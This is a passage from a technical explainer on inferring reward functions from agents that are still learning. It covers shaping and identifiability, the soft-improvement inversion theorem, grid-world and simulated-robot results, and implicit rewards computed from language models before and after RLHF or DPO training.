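# Inferring Rewards from How an Agent Learns

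## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and what changes when the agent is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from an agent's behaviour, the reward that the agent is trying to maximise. Stuart Russell proposed it in 1998, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It suits tasks that people can demonstrate but whose reward is hard to write down, such as driving a car or flying a helicopter.

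Nearly all work on inferring rewards from behaviour assumes that the observed agent is an expert. Since 2019, a smaller body of work has studied agents that are still learning. In this setting, an observer infers the reward from how the agent's behaviour changes as it improves.

### A game with unknown rules

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduces the idea with an example. Alice's grandfather offers to teach her and her friend Bob a traditional board game, but he and Alice speak only Japanese and Bob speaks only French. Bob understands none of the rules and can only watch as Alice practises against her grandfather until she can beat him. The question is whether Bob could work out the aim of the game from watching her improve, and perhaps end up playing better than either of them.

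Reinforcement learning has a standard vocabulary for Alice's side of the story. The state s is the position on the board when it is her turn, and an action a is a legal move. After her move and her grandfather's reply the board is in a new state s', with some probability P(s'|s,a); these probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. The reward function r(s,a) attaches a number to each move in each position, say 1 for a move that wins and 0 for any other. Her policy π(a|s) is the probability that she plays a in position s, and it covers every position, including ones she has never reached. States, actions, dynamics, reward and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 make up a Markov decision process. Alice is looking for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

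J(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The discount makes an early win worth more than a late one. At γ = 0.9, a win ten moves from now counts for about 0.35. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from playing move a in position s and then following the policy. The advantage of a is its Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in s.

Bob works with the same process but doesn't know the reward. In the standard IRL problem, as described in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the observer knows the dynamics and has trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) from an expert's policy. The task is to find a reward function under which that policy is optimal.

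Few researchers assume that the agent is perfectly optimal. A common alternative is the Boltzmann policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), so the agent makes mistakes, but serious ones are rare and become rarer as β grows. The policy still stays fixed while the observer watches. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, call this assumption stationarity. They note that the vast majority of IRL work makes it, including work on demonstrators who plan badly or hold false beliefs about their environment. Alice violates it because she plays differently every week.

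### Why an expert's policy fits many rewards

Even if Bob had a perfect player's complete policy, with the right move for every position, he could not determine the reward from it. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the reward, and up to which transformations. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that infinitely many rewards fit an expert's behaviour, however many demonstrations the observer collects. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces reward inference as an ill-posed problem.

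A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the perfect player's. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number doesn't change how the player behaves, since a player who gets 100 for a win plays exactly like one who gets 1. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. But board games end, so adding a constant can change which policy is best. If Alice gets an extra point per move at γ = 0.9, a game she can prolong forever is worth 10, while winning immediately is worth 2, so she should stall.

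Reward shaping is the subtle one. Take any function f that assigns a number to each state (zero where the task is over), and replace r by

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + f(s) − γE[f(s')]

where the expectation runs over the next state s'. Along any sequence of moves the added terms come to f(s₀) − γf(s₁) + γf(s₁) − γ²f(s₂) + …, and everything cancels except f(s₀). The return from a given starting position therefore shifts by the same amount whatever policy the player follows. (In an endless task, adding a constant c is just the special case f = c/(1 − γ).) Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any change other than shaping and positive rescaling can spoil the optimal policy in some environment.

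A toy version of Alice's game shows how much a shaped reward can differ from the original. From the opening she can hold the centre, which leads to a strong position and a win on her next move, or grab a loose piece, which leads to a weak position and a loss. The true reward is 1 for the winning move and 0 otherwise, so at γ = 0.9 holding is worth 0.9 and grabbing is worth 0. Now set f to −1 in the weak position and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is 0.9 for grabbing the piece and −1 for the following move, so grabbing is still worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Both opening moves keep their old values and the perfect player still holds the centre, although anyone who inspected the shaped rewards would think that the game rewards captures.

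Within a single environment, even more rewards fit the behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which rewards fit an optimal policy that plays every best move some of the time. The zero reward doesn't fit, because it makes all moves equally good, so the player would sometimes play every legal move. Any other reward fits as long as the same moves remain best in each position and all others are worse, by any amount. Bob can therefore learn that grabbing the piece is worse than holding the centre, but not how much worse.

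He can use any of the surviving rewards if he only wants to beat the same grandfather at the same game, because he would choose the same moves under all of them. The choice of reward matters once something changes. Suppose a house rule makes the grab lead to the strong position too. The two opening moves are now equally good under the true reward, but if he leaves the shaped numbers unchanged, the grab scores 1.8 and the other move 0.9.

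One remedy is to watch the expert under different dynamics. Two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough, according to work that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on. Watching an agent that is still learning also shows several policies that stem from a single reward, and it does not require a second environment.

### The learner and the observer

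Two groups posed this version of the problem in 2019. Jacq and colleagues presented theirs at a machine-learning conference in June and proved that, under one specific learning rule, two consecutive policies are enough to recover the reward up to shaping. Vincent Kubala, George Konidaris and Amy Greenwald of Brown University published a four-page paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Learning Agent*, in the *Extended Abstracts* of RLDM, a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making. They wanted a method for practical cases where the only available demonstrator is not yet an expert, where an observer who knows the environment wants to advise someone still learning it, or where one agent needs to predict another that is learning how to deal with the first.

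In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, treat the problem formally, with human preferences in mind, and prove what an observer can and cannot infer under weak assumptions about the learner. They consider the closest precedent to be another 2019 paper, in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues study a robot that assists a person in a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs.

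In general terms, the learner passes through a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. A learning rule L turns the current policy, and the experience D that the learner gathers under it, into the next policy:

πₖ₊₁ = L(πₖ, Dₖ, r)

The formula includes the reward because the learner collects it as it learns. The observer sees the behaviour but never the rewards, and has to find a reward function that explains how each policy changes into the next. A standard IRL method would try to explain only the last policy. On this view, an expert is a learner whose update rule no longer changes its policy.

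Researchers assume very different things about L. Jacq and colleagues' basic requirement is that each policy improves on the last, so J(πₖ₊₁) must exceed J(πₖ). Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, object that people make mistakes as they learn and sometimes get worse before they get better. They assume instead that each update follows the gradient of the return, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the return fastest. Kubala and colleagues treat the rule as unknown and infer it together with the reward. They concentrate on rules with three parts: the learner's initial Q-values, the formula that revises them after each experience, and the way the learner turns them into choices.

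The difficulty of the observer's task depends just as much on the data. The observer has the most information when it can see the learner's policy parameters, such as the saved weights of a neural network after each update. Ramponi and colleagues start with this case, and also assume the observer knows the size of each step. Nobody can get such data from a person or an animal. A snapshot of the policy provides slightly less information. It gives the probability of every action in every state at a given stage, but not the parameters that produce those probabilities. The 2019 inversion proof uses two such snapshots and full knowledge of the dynamics.

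More often the observer has only batches of trajectories, one batch per policy, and must first estimate each policy from its batch. Errors in these estimates carry over into the inferred reward. In simulation, the batches can be large. Jacq and colleagues supply 1,000 state-action pairs after every update in their grid-world tests. Bob has such batches if Alice revises her strategy only between games. If she revises it between moves, he has only a single stream of states and actions, and every move may come from a different policy. Kubala and colleagues work with such a stream, and so do Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose observer must give a new estimate after every step of one long episode.

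### Informative mistakes and misleading ones

Experts encounter a narrow range of situations. If Alice is an expert, she never takes the loose piece, so Bob never sees the weak position that results or learns what she thinks of it. A beginner takes it, loses, and stops taking it, from which Bob can infer that something about the line was bad. Jacq and colleagues' main reason for expecting more from a learner than from an expert is that a learner shows what to avoid as well as what to do. Ramponi and colleagues make the same argument using a driver on an unfamiliar circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that a practised driver would seldom enter. Learners also choose among inferior options. If Alice gives up a terrible move for a mediocre one, Bob sees a preference between two moves that an expert would never play.

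Early behaviour is hard to interpret because it reflects ignorance as well as preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film service whose user tries a range of genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The early choices alone would suggest that the user liked whatever they tried first. Giles and Chan give two more examples: a person who labels images before properly understanding the instructions, and a person who gets quicker at showing a robot a task as they learn how the equipment behaves. The simulated learner in Kubala and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case. It initially believes that every action is equally likely to lead to any state, so at first it has no reason to prefer one action to another, whatever its reward.

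Experimenters commonly let demonstrators practise before recording them, which Giles and Chan think is sensible for methods that assume a fixed policy. This keeps misleading data out of the recordings, but it also leaves out the demonstrators' corrections.

Even an observer who allows for learning can mistake a learner's starting beliefs for its reward. If Alice has the shaped reward in the earlier toy game and all her Q-values start at zero, her first grab earns 0.9, so captures attract her until her estimate reflects the charge on the following move. Under the true reward, a grab earns nothing and she goes through no such phase. The two rewards lead to the same expert behaviour but different behaviour during learning, which seems to help Bob tell them apart.

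But Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several common learning rules, a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as one with the original reward and suitably shifted initial Q-values. In the toy game, the second learner corresponds to Alice caring only about winning but initially believing that the weak position is worth 1. Unless Bob knows something about Alice's initial beliefs, he cannot tell whether she values captures themselves or overestimates the positions they lead to.

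## Recovering a reward from two successive policies

To infer Alice's reward from her changing play, Bob has to assume something about how she updates her policy. Jacq and colleagues assume a softened version of greedy improvement, with a bonus for keeping her choices random. Under the textbook greedy rule, Alice calculates the Q-value of every move under her current policy and then, in each position, switches to the move with the highest value. They reject this rule because a greedy learner plays the same move every time it reaches a position, whereas real learners explore.

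### Soft policy improvement

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning replaces the ordinary return with

J_soft(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + αH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) is the entropy of the policy in state s. The entropy is 0 if Alice always plays the same move there, and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 if she picks among three moves at random. The number α sets how much reward she would give up for that randomness.

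The soft Q-function counts the same bonus. It satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[ Q(s',a') − α ln π(a'|s') ]

where a' is the move that the policy picks in s'. On average, the term −α ln π(a'|s') is just the entropy bonus at s'.

Now let π₁ be Alice's current policy and Q₁ its soft Q-function. A soft policy improvement takes her to

π₂(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials over all moves in s, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Boltzmann policy with β = 1/α. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, proved that the update never lowers the soft Q-value of any action in any state, and that repeating it leads to the optimal policy. "Optimal" here includes the entropy bonus. If Alice happened to start with perfect play, a soft improvement would loosen it and she would lose more games.

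### Running the update backwards

Bob knows π₁ and π₂ and wants r. Taking logarithms of the update gives

α ln π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s,a) − α ln Z(s)

He can compute the left side. The right side is the Q-value he wants, minus an unknown number that is the same for every move in the position.

That unknown number turns out to be harmless, because of how shaping acts on soft Q-values. If f(s) − γE[f(s')] is added to the reward, then the soft Q-value of every move in s rises by exactly f(s). (Put Q + f into the equation for the soft Q-function, and the f(s') inside the expectation cancels the −γE[f(s')].) So choose f(s) = −α ln Z(s). Then α ln π₂ is the soft Q-function of π₁ under a shaped reward r̄ = r + f(s) − γE[f(s')], and it must satisfy the same equation as any other soft Q-function:

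α ln π₂(a|s) = r̄(s,a) + γE[ α ln π₂(a'|s') − α ln π₁(a'|s') ]

Here a' comes from π₁. The average of ln π₁(a'|s') − ln π₂(a'|s') under π₁ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π₁(·|s')‖π₂(·|s')), a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they are the same. Rearranging gives the inversion theorem:

r̄(s,a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγE[ KL(π₁(·|s')‖π₂(·|s')) ]

An observer who has both policies and knows the dynamics, γ and α can compute the right-hand side. The resulting reward differs from the true reward only by shaping. It has the same optimal policy because shaping does not affect soft improvements, and the optimal policy is the one that a soft improvement leaves unchanged.

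Multiplied by α, the KL term equals α ln Z(s') minus the value of s' under π₁. This difference is the amount Alice would gain at s' by using her improved policy there for one move. Her Q-values for earlier moves leave out this gain because they are calculated as if she will keep playing as badly as before, and the KL term adds it back.

### An example with one position

Suppose a game consists of a single choice among three moves with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and α = 1. There is no next state, so the soft Q-values are just the rewards. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and normalizing them gives the new policy π₂ ≈ (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Bob takes the logarithms of these probabilities and gets −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. These are the true rewards minus 2.41, so the differences between moves are unchanged.

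He never used π₁, so he would have found the same numbers if Alice had started by playing at random or by always preferring the worst move. If the same choice repeats forever, π₁ enters through the KL term, but it adds the same amount to all three rewards, so it doesn't help him work out which move is better.

The first policy drops out because the model lets Alice jump straight to the optimum. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, treat soft improvement as the largest step in a family of updates. For a single state, the family is

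π₂(a) ∝ π₁(a)^(1−ηα) exp(ηr(a))

with step size η. At η = 1/α the exponent on π₁ is zero and the learner reaches the optimal policy in one update. With smaller steps, the learner keeps some of its old habits. Let Alice begin at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), strongly attached to the worst move, and take a half-size step. She arrives at about (0.38, 0.23, 0.39). If Bob still applies the inversion formula, he concludes that the worst move is the best one, even though Alice has just cut its probability in half. An observer who knew the step size could correct for the old policy, but the 2019 formula has no place for it.

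### An example with two steps

In a longer game, one soft improvement usually isn't enough to reach the optimum, and the KL term matters. Suppose Alice can open with a safe move, which scores 3 and ends the game, or a risky one, which scores 0 but gives her a second move. On the second move she can play well for 4 or badly for 0. Let α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let π₁ choose between the two options with equal probability on each move.

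Under the coin toss, the second position is worth 2 points on average plus an entropy bonus of 0.69. Discounted, that comes to 2.42, which is less than 3, so π₂ opens safely 64% of the time. But π₂ also plays the good second move 98% of the time. With play like that the second position is worth 4.02, or 3.62 after discounting, and the optimal policy takes the risk 65% of the time. Bob's calculation looks like this:

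| Move | True reward | π₂ | ln π₂ | 0.9 × KL at next position | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky opening | 0 | 0.36 | −1.02 | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| Safe opening | 3 | 0.64 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Good second move | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Bad second move | 0 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0 | −4.02 |

The recovered numbers are very different from the true ones, but they lead to the right behaviour. The second position is now worth 0, so the risky opening is ahead by 0.17 + 0.45 = 0.62, the same lead it has under the true reward. If Bob had left out the KL term, the safe opening would have been ahead by 0.58 and he would have ended up playing π₂.

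Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that, in general, the rewards consistent with a single soft-optimal policy π are exactly α ln π(a|s) plus any shaping. Under the reward α ln π₂ alone, Alice therefore has nothing left to learn, and an observer who optimised it would only imitate her, whereas adding the KL term lets Bob outperform her.

The same theorem implies that an expert who follows a soft-optimal policy also reveals the reward up to shaping, because the probability of each inferior move shows how much worse it is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to much more general state and action spaces. The extra detail, compared with the perfect player of the previous section, therefore comes from the assumption about how agents randomise, not from watching them learn. Watching Alice learn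 only allows Bob to infer the reward before she has finished learning.

Cao and colleagues also offer a counting argument for why the shaping ambiguity remains. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The n numbers left undetermined, one per state, make up the shaping function f. Alice's initial policy doesn't help determine them, since she could have started with any policy. Further soft improvements don't help either, because shaping leaves them all unchanged.

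Bob can do better if he knows that the reward depends only on the state. He can then look for a state-only reward and a shaping function that add up to r̄. In a deterministic environment, this recovers the true reward up to a constant.

### Working from recorded behaviour

For an observer who has only batches of trajectories, Jacq and colleagues give an algorithm with four stages.

The method first clones each policy by fitting a model that makes the recorded actions as likely as possible. An entropy bonus keeps the clones from becoming too deterministic.

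The algorithm then estimates the KL divergence between each pair of consecutive policies. For each pair, it trains a separate model ρₖ(s) to predict ln πₖ(a|s) − ln πₖ₊₁(a|s) at the states and actions in the batch from πₖ. Because the model is trained on squared error, its prediction approaches the average of this difference under πₖ, which is the KL divergence. Jacq and colleagues found that separate networks gave less noisy targets and better rewards than computing the divergences directly from the clones.

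The inversion formula now gives one target per update, α ln πₖ₊₁(a|s) + αγρₖ(s'), with the observed next state in place of the expectation. These targets disagree with each other even when the learner follows the assumed rule exactly, because each contains its own shaping. The algorithm therefore fits one common reward r_φ, and a separate shaping function fₖ for each update, by minimising the consistency loss

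Σₖ Σ ( targetₖ(s,a,s') − r_φ(s,a) − fₖ(s) + γfₖ(s') )²

where the inner sum runs over the transitions in batch k.

In large environments this fit got stuck on rewards that failed to generalise to unfamiliar states. Jacq and colleagues therefore initialised r_φ before the fit, as the log-probability of the learner's last observed actions. If the last two policies were identical and optimal, the KL term would vanish and this initial reward would already be correct up to scale. Otherwise it is an imitation reward that the consistency fit has to improve on. In the robot experiments below, the initialisation ran for 3,000 gradient steps and the consistency fit for 1,000. Jacq and colleagues do not report how well an observer does with the initial reward alone, so it is hard to tell how much the learner's updates contributed.

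Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Learning from Learners*, proved that if a reward estimate predicts the learner's next policy with an error below δ in every log-probability, then it lies within δα(1 + γ) of the true reward, up to shaping. This bound is reassuring for common actions, but for rare ones a small error in probability can be a large error in log-probability. Mistaking a probability of 1% for 0.5% is an error of 0.69, and if Bob sees a position forty times, he will probably never see a 1% move there.

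### Grid-world results

Jacq and colleagues first tested the theorem in a small deterministic grid world, with the goal in one corner and a smaller reward in another that draws the agent along the way. They set γ = 0.96 and α = 0.3, and gave the observer two exact policies: a uniformly random one, which scored −19.7, and its soft improvement, which scored 0.72. An agent that optimised the recovered reward scored 5.68, matching the optimal policy up to rounding error. The search for a state-only reward also recovered the true reward up to a small constant. This experiment checks the algebra, since the learner followed the assumed rule perfectly and the observer had nothing to estimate.

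The next test was harder because the observer had only 1,000 state-action pairs per policy and three of the four learners did not follow the rule. Soft value iteration updates a table of values without fully evaluating each policy first. Q-learning adjusts its value estimates from individual experiences. The experimenters created the "random improvements" by interpolating between the uniform policy and the optimal one, without using a learning algorithm. The scores are averages over ten runs.

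| Learner | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer equals or outperforms the learner whatever algorithm the learner uses. This overstates the result for Q-learning, where the observer's average is lower than the learner's. The gap is small compared with the spread between runs, but fifty updates gave the observer no visible advantage. This is probably because Q-learning changes its estimates only for the moves it tries. Its policy stays the same where it has tried nothing new, and the formula treats an unchanged policy as a finished one.

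The observer's large gain on the random improvements doesn't show that the method copes with erratic learners, because each of these policies is a step along a straight line to the optimum, a direction that a real learner has to discover. The results for the two soft algorithms are more convincing.

The observer also assumed α = 0.7 in all four cases, whereas the soft algorithms used 0.3. Both terms of the inversion formula contain α as a factor, so the wrong value only multiplies the recovered reward by 7/3. An agent without an entropy bonus would behave the same way with either scale. An agent that keeps its bonus at 0.3 would explore too little, because the rewards are now larger relative to the bonus.

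Caliskan and colleagues later applied the formula to several agents that learn at the same time. Simultaneous updates can leave every agent worse off, because each improves against opponents who are about to change. The inversion still works because it relies on the form of the update, not on whether the update helps. In a 3 × 3 grid with two agents, the recovered rewards had average correlations with the true ones of 0.54 when both agents had the same kind of reward and 0.44 when they had different kinds. Part of this correlation arises because the candidate rewards were similar to each other. In a cross-check, the estimates correlated at 0.55 and 0.47 with the right reward function, and at 0.40 and 0.32 with the wrong one.

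### Simulated robots

For larger problems, Jacq and colleagues used four simulated robots from OpenAI's Gym suite: Reacher, an arm that moves to a target; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; Ant, which has four legs; and Hopper, which has one. The learners trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm. PPO isn't soft policy iteration, but it suits the method because its policies are stochastic and it collects each batch of experience with a fixed policy, so the observer can estimate one policy at a time. After each selected update, the observer received 2,048 state-action pairs, one thirty-second of what the learner had gathered.

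The observer then trained on the recovered reward, also with PPO, and the experimenters scored it on the true reward. They set the scale so that the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1. If a learner had gone from 100 points to 200 while the observer watched, a score of 1.5 would mean the observer earned 250 points.

| Robot | PPO updates shown to the observer | Observer's score |
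|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

On three of the four robots, the observer outperformed the learner it had watched, without seeing the true reward. Jacq and colleagues compare these scores with published results for two standard IRL methods, which are mostly near 1. They note that the comparison is loose, because those methods aim to imitate and started from near-optimal experts, whereas these learners had stopped early and left more room for improvement.

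The observer's initial policy was a clone of the learner's last observed behaviour, so its score began near 1 rather than 0. Jacq and colleagues justify this by arguing that the observer has in effect already used the learner's training steps. That is reasonable if the aim is to surpass the learner, but it means that the recovered reward accounts for only the last 0.4 or 0.5 of each score. The observer also trained for another 30 updates, or 2 million steps in the environment. A learner that had continued training on the true reward for as long would presumably have improved too, but the table of scores does not include one.

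Training on a recovered reward can make the observer worse, as it did on Hopper. The observer started from a clone of the learner's last observed policy but ended with a score of −0.99, about as far below the learner's first observed policy as the last one was above it. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the cause is falling over, which this robot does often early in its training. A fall is an absorbing state, one that the robot can't leave, and the observer may have taken it for something rewarding. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes related biases in imitation methods and corrects them by learning rewards for absorbing states as well. Adding a constant to every reward matters here, as it does in board games, because if each step spent standing has a small negative reward, the robot can avoid further penalties by falling. The method failed on Hopper again when Ramponi and colleagues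 compared it with their gradient-based one, this time with observers that started from the learner's initial policy.

The choice of updates also affects how to read the scores. Jacq and colleagues picked early updates for Reacher because it converges quickly, later ones for HalfCheetah, and widely spaced ones for Ant and Hopper because their trajectories were noisier. When only every fifth update is used, the formula treats five PPO steps as a single soft improvement. The selection also sets the scale, because 0 and 1 correspond to the start and end of the observed stretch. If the learner improved little during that stretch, a modest absolute gain by the observer becomes a high score. They give no results for other selections, so it is unknown how much the scores depend on this choice.

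## Recovering a reward from a language model before and after training

An observer can get unusually good data from language models because some developers publish a model's weights from both before and after its final training. Anyone can then compute the exact probability of an answer under each version, without cloning policies from recorded behaviour. Unlike soft policy improvement, the usual form of this training keeps the starting policy in the formula.

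A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It is simplest to treat the prompt x as the state and the whole answer y as a single action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on that reward model. The scores are only reliable for answers like those people compared, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the language model as it was when this stage began:

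maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))

A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

### The log-ratio identity

For a given prompt, define the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π*(·|x))

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the optimum, and the reward behind it is

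r(x,y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. An observer with both models can compute it, apart from the scale β.

The second term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can't be recovered from the two models. If a developer added 10 points to the reward for every possible answer to one prompt, the trained model would be the same. The observer therefore can't compare the rewards of answers to different prompts, or tell whether the favoured answer to a prompt was good or merely the least bad.

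The formula for the optimum is older, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) made the rearranged version famous. The paper used it to train models, not to investigate trained ones. In the standard model of human comparisons, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂), so the unknown β ln Z(x) cancels. The method (DPO) adjusts the language model until its log ratios predict people's choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The paper also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward differs from some log ratio only by a term depending on the prompt, so the method loses no generality.

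### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a stock phrase with reward 0 and a specific reply with reward 1. The reference model uses the stock phrase 90% of the time, and β = 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | π_ref | π_ref × exp(r/β) | Trained π | β ln(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Specific reply | 1 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

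The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.64, and dividing each entry by Z gives the trained probabilities. The log ratios differ by 1, as do the rewards, and the missing constant β ln Z is 0.25. The trained model still gives the stock phrase a higher probability, so an observer who looked only at the later snapshot would rank the answers in the wrong order.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation works because training reached the optimum, the penalty was the assumed one, and the observer had the true starting model.

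If the developer stops when the specific reply has only reached 25%, the log ratios are 0.55 apart instead of 1. With more answers, stopping early can also change their order. For example, a third answer could have the highest reward, 2, but appear only once in a thousand tries under the reference model, with that probability taken from the specific reply. Under a plain policy-gradient update, an answer's score before conversion to a probability changes in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. The first step therefore raises the specific reply's score nearly fifty times as much as the third answer's, and the log ratio ranks the specific reply first. Intermediate checkpoints could at least show whether the model was still changing when training stopped.

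If the developer penalises KL(π_ref‖π) instead, the optimum satisfies r = c − βπ_ref/π, where c depends only on the prompt. The ratio π/π_ref still ranks the answers correctly, but its logarithm gives the wrong differences in reward between them. With no penalty, the optimum is to always give the best answer, and the size of the log ratio mostly reflects how long training ran.

Using the wrong reference model can cause a larger error. Suppose the observer has only an earlier checkpoint, which gave the two answers equal probability, and an intermediate round of training taught the model its stock phrase. Comparing the final model with this checkpoint puts the stock phrase ahead by 0.10, because the observer attributes the effect of the intermediate training to the reward. Missing reference models are a practical problem even for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had none for their dialogue data,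 so they made a substitute by training an off-the-shelf model on the answers people had preferred.

None of these failures produces a warning, because almost any two models have a log ratio. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) computed the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, although neither model was trained from the other. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. This comparison of the two models is informative, but no developer trained a model on that reward.

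### How well the log ratio ranks answers

An implicit reward can be useful for choosing between answers even if it isn't the reward used in training. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with the usual explicit kind, which adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same comparisons and loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked the better answer higher. Guessing would score 50%.

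| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models do worst when the wording changes but the subject doesn't. In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time, far below chance. Their analysis of the training updates suggests this happens because different wordings of the same thought compete for probability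 at the same point in a sentence. Making one wording more likely can make the others less likely, which lowers the reward computed from the log ratio.

They tested another explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly without ever producing a correct cycle. This is possible because the log ratio measures relative change, so an answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gets a high reward even though the model will almost never produce it.

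Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, had better results in mathematics. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, marked only as right or wrong, and used the log ratio to score each step of new solutions. Adding up the log ratios of an unfinished solution's tokens gives

β ln E[exp(r(x,y)/β)]

where the expectation runs over the ways the reference model might finish it. This is a kind of Q-value, and the change from one step to the next is the reward for that step. When the DPO-trained version chose among 64 solutions by an untrained copy of the same Llama model, accuracy rose from 44.6% for a single attempt to 57.0%. Averaged over three solution-writing models and several sample sizes, it reached 50.4%, against 47.8% for their reimplementation of a method that needs a label for every step.

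Much of this success is possible without comparing the two models. A single attempt averaged 39.1%, and the untrained Llama model already reached 45.8% by favouring solutions to which it assigned high probability. Dropping the reference model from the trained scorer also had little effect.

The model's own accuracy at solving problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8% with training. The identity implies that its accuracy would have risen if its log ratios had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. So the implicit reward probably overrates some of the wrong answers that this model tends to write, even though it is good at choosing among other models' solutions. The implicit reward is also poor at locating mistakes. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues' approach scores only 23.8 to 25.4 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in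 a solution. The score is an F1 that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

### Whether it is the reward used in training

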